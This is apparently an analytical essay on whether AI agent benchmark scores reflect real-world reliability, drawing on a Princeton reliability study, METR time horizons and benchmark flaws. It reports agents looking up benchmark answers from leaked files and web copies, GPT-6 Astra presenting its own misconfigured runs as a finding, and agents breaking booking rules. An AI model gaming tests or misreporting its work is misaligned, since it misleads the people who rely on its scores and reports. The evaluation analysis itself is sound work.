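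The effort setting is probably the easiest condition to overlook. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, over five times the price of the $5 human review in the break-even example. It was the most expensive of the 73 models ranked on cost. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks. A company that follows this advice will use a different model and a lower effort setting than the ones that produced the score of 65.

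### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability has kept up with accuracy. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. One was GAIA, which has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The other was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

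The researchers then varied the conditions, first by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction. In another set of runs, they introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%, and in another they changed the names and formats that the tools used. Agents rated their own confidence after each task, and a language model checked the records for broken rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

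The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- Consistency combines the agreement between outcomes with how similar the agent's actions and costs were from run to run.
- Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

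Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In repeated runs, agents usually chose the same kinds of action but in different orders, and their costs varied widely. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to be more confident about successes than about failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

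Princeton's leaderboard for the study shows that discrimination depends little on accuracy. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, and the least accurate, at 16.7%, has 0.57. Random confidence would score about 0.5. The most accurate agent's predictability score is 0.81, but it would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% confidence on every task. An owner who used this agent's confidence to decide which tasks a person should handle would gain almost nothing.

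Paraphrasing an agent's instructions could change whether it qualifies for autonomy. The agent with the highest overall reliability succeeds 74.6% of the time and keeps 84% of its accuracy when the instructions are reworded, so it would succeed on roughly 63% of paraphrased tasks. In the earlier break-even example, the highest acceptable failure rate was 31% when each failure cost $20. This agent fails about 25% of the time with the original wording, which is within the limit, but would fail about 37% of the time with paraphrases, which is over it. Some of the drop may come from errors in the paraphrases, since they were written by GPT-4o, an old model that could have lost details.

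The claim that accuracy has risen faster than reliability depends partly on the scales. Weak agents start with high reliability scores, because an agent that rarely succeeds can do no worse when tools fail. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has a perfect score for coping with faults. Its overall reliability is 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the best agent. That small difference in raw scores means the best agent's shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% smaller, while its failure rate is 70% smaller. This compares two agents on a leaderboard, not progress over time, but it suggests that reliability lags less than a chart of the raw scores implies. The poor discrimination scores are stronger evidence of a problem, because they don't depend on this comparison.

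The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each used only one harness. A language model judged whether agents broke rules. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at their most accurate settings. The airline set has only 26 tasks, so even with five runs of each, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 6 points if half the variance of a single run comes from differences between tasks.

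### Whether capability will bring reliability

For an agent that sometimes fails, accuracy does not show whether its failures are predictable, or how much worse it would do after a small change to the request. One objection to scoring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of an agent that never fails, because it gives the same result every time and can always state full confidence. But they say current agents are far from that point and will probably keep failing some benchmark tasks, since researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

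How strong this reply is depends on the level of accuracy. If an agent's average success is a, its outcome consistency must lie between (2a − 1)² and 1:

| Average success | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent with 50% accuracy can be consistent or inconsistent, but one with 99% accuracy must be almost entirely consistent. The reply is therefore convincing for most current benchmarks and weaker for simple jobs that agents already do almost perfectly. Even at 99% accuracy, the remaining failures could do any amount of harm.

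A second objection is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can weight each measure to suit their work, or leave it out. That is reasonable for an owner who chooses the weights before seeing any results, but a seller could choose the weights that make its agent look best. The researchers warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the failures behind them, and that organisations might use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

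METR's measurements give more support to the view that reliability improves with capability. METR found that 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter and both double every 3.6 months, then within seven to nine months agents should succeed 80% of the time on tasks they now complete half the time. The failure rate on a fixed task should also keep falling. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, an agent that fails 20% of the time would fail about 13% of the time after its horizon doubles, and 8% after it doubles again.

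Both findings can be true, because METR and Princeton measure different things. METR's 80% horizon is based on average success, so a model can extend it by solving more tasks without getting better at recognising its failures. Princeton tries to measure reliability separately from average success. METR's finding is probably more relevant to an owner whose agent does the same job year after year, since expected losses depend on how often the agent fails. An owner who gives each new model the longest tasks it can manage may see as many failures as before. An owner who wants the agent to hand over difficult cases needs better discrimination, which has not reliably improved as models have become more capable.

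### Errors that make agents look better

Some published scores are wrong. When Princeton checked its test software for GAIA, it found three leaks. A folder that agents could open held a file with the correct answer alongside the question. Some folder names showed that the task came from GAIA, which made the answers easier to find. Many agents also went straight to websites with copies of the benchmark and looked up the answers. Princeton removed the answers and the revealing names, and blocked common sites that host copies.

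Even a few leaked answers matter when an agent is close to a threshold. If an agent can do 60% of tasks on its own and looks up the answers to a random tenth of all the tasks, its score rises to 64%, but it still fails 40% of the owner's tasks, which have no answer file. The increase is larger for weaker agents because they have more failures to turn into successes. An owner can check for leaks by reading the records of successful runs, where it is easy to see an agent go straight from the question to an answer file.

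Misapplying a formula can also produce false scores. The best-of-k formula counts runs, but Jiang and colleagues describe software that applies it to unit tests. Suppose an agent makes one attempt at a program and fails, passing only eight of the ten tests. Treating the tests as runs gives a "best-of-3" of 100%, because any three tests include at least one that the program passed.

Careless quotation can turn a hypothetical example into a statistic. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each independent run. It would then succeed three times in a row 34.3% of the time. Someone who leaves out the assumption would be reporting, as a finding, that agents fall from 70% to 34% over three attempts. One warning sign is that 34.3% is exactly 0.7³, a match that tests rarely produce because real tasks differ in difficulty.

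Research papers contain many hypothetical examples that readers could mistake for measured results. To explain calibration, Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that is right only 55% of the time when it states 90% confidence. To explain consistency in cost, they describe another that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next. Before quoting such a figure, a reader should find the model, the tasks and the number of runs behind it.

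### Errors that make agents look worse

Other errors lower scores. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. If every error had made the grader reject correct work, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose substantially across agents. Calibration also improved, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. GPT-4o's 2024 average of 35.2% on the airline tasks came from the original set, so it probably understated what the agent could do.

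Princeton's GAIA software had faults of this kind as well as leaks. A missing component made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, and the agents had a function for reading restricted files but none for writing them. One test can therefore be too generous on some tasks and too harsh on others, and knowing about the leaks alone was not enough to predict whether the original scores were too high or too low.

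Faulty benchmarks appear to be common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch recently judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but enough to justify looking for a review of a benchmark before relying on it.

Published tests also fall behind the models. The newest models in the Princeton study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and all three developers have since released stronger ones. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5 scored 24.7%, and Fable 5.1, released within about three months, scored 52.6%. An owner's decision to rule out agents for this kind of work based on the first score would have been out of date by the autumn. A stronger model still needs its own reliability tests, since the Princeton study found that accuracy and discrimination do not always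 improve together.

Benchmarks can also become harder as agents improve, because testers remove the tasks that agents have mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The 65% average therefore excludes the task the agent was closest to ready for, so someone who looked only at that average might have missed the one job worth handing over.

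### How far the charge of overstatement holds

Errors in published figures are weak evidence that the results overstate readiness, because the known errors go in both directions and testers usually correct them once somebody notices. Outside results also sometimes confirm a developer's own. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science in Anthropic's set-up and 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which uses three runs per task in Claude Code.

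The charge is stronger when people use an accurate figure to answer a question it doesn't measure. Epoch's 65% correctly measures how many requirements the models met, but one unmet requirement can make the rest worthless. In one Epoch task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Much of that report could have been correct, yet anyone who acted on its main conclusion would have been misled. A human reviewer might notice the mistake, so the score could be a fair guide to how useful the agent is as an assistant, but it overstates how ready the agent is to publish research alone.

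Epoch's result does not prove that agents can do no office work unaided. If none of 11 randomly chosen tasks is acceptable, the true share of acceptable tasks could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Epoch's tasks were not a random sample, and Epoch had already found at least one task, the chart-making example, that an agent could usually do.

Whether a published average overstates readiness depends on the work. For labelling product photos, average success is the right statistic, and it overstates readiness mainly when the owner's photos are harder than the test's or the owner pays for less effort than the test used. For a refund agent that could leak customer details, even a correct average leaves out the most important information, which is the risk of a leak.

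Average scores are easier to defend as fair when they are used to compare models. A faulty answer key that lowers every model's score may leave their order unchanged, which probably helps explain why Hardy and colleagues found rankings of agents more reliable than the scores themselves. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the 27.9-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 is more than four times its standard error, even if each score has the largest standard error Vellum gives. The gap between Opus 5 (29.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (22.4%) is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it is weak evidence that Opus 5 is better.

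An overall ranking can still mislead a buyer who needs one kind of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, and Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Kan and colleagues likewise rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but consider it bad at software engineering. Rankings can also depend on the type of grading. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 generally beats Opus 5.5 on the benchmarks Anthropic chose, but Opus 5.5 still leads on two where a judge assesses a finished piece of work.

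Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. Lee reports a score of 164 for Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, but Mantell and Stewart's newsletter of 23 October reports 166, tied with Gemini 4 Argon. The scores probably differ because Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in. A buyer who compared Gemini 4 Argon's 166 with the older score for Fable 5.1 would see a two-point lead, although Epoch's own comparison shows a tie.
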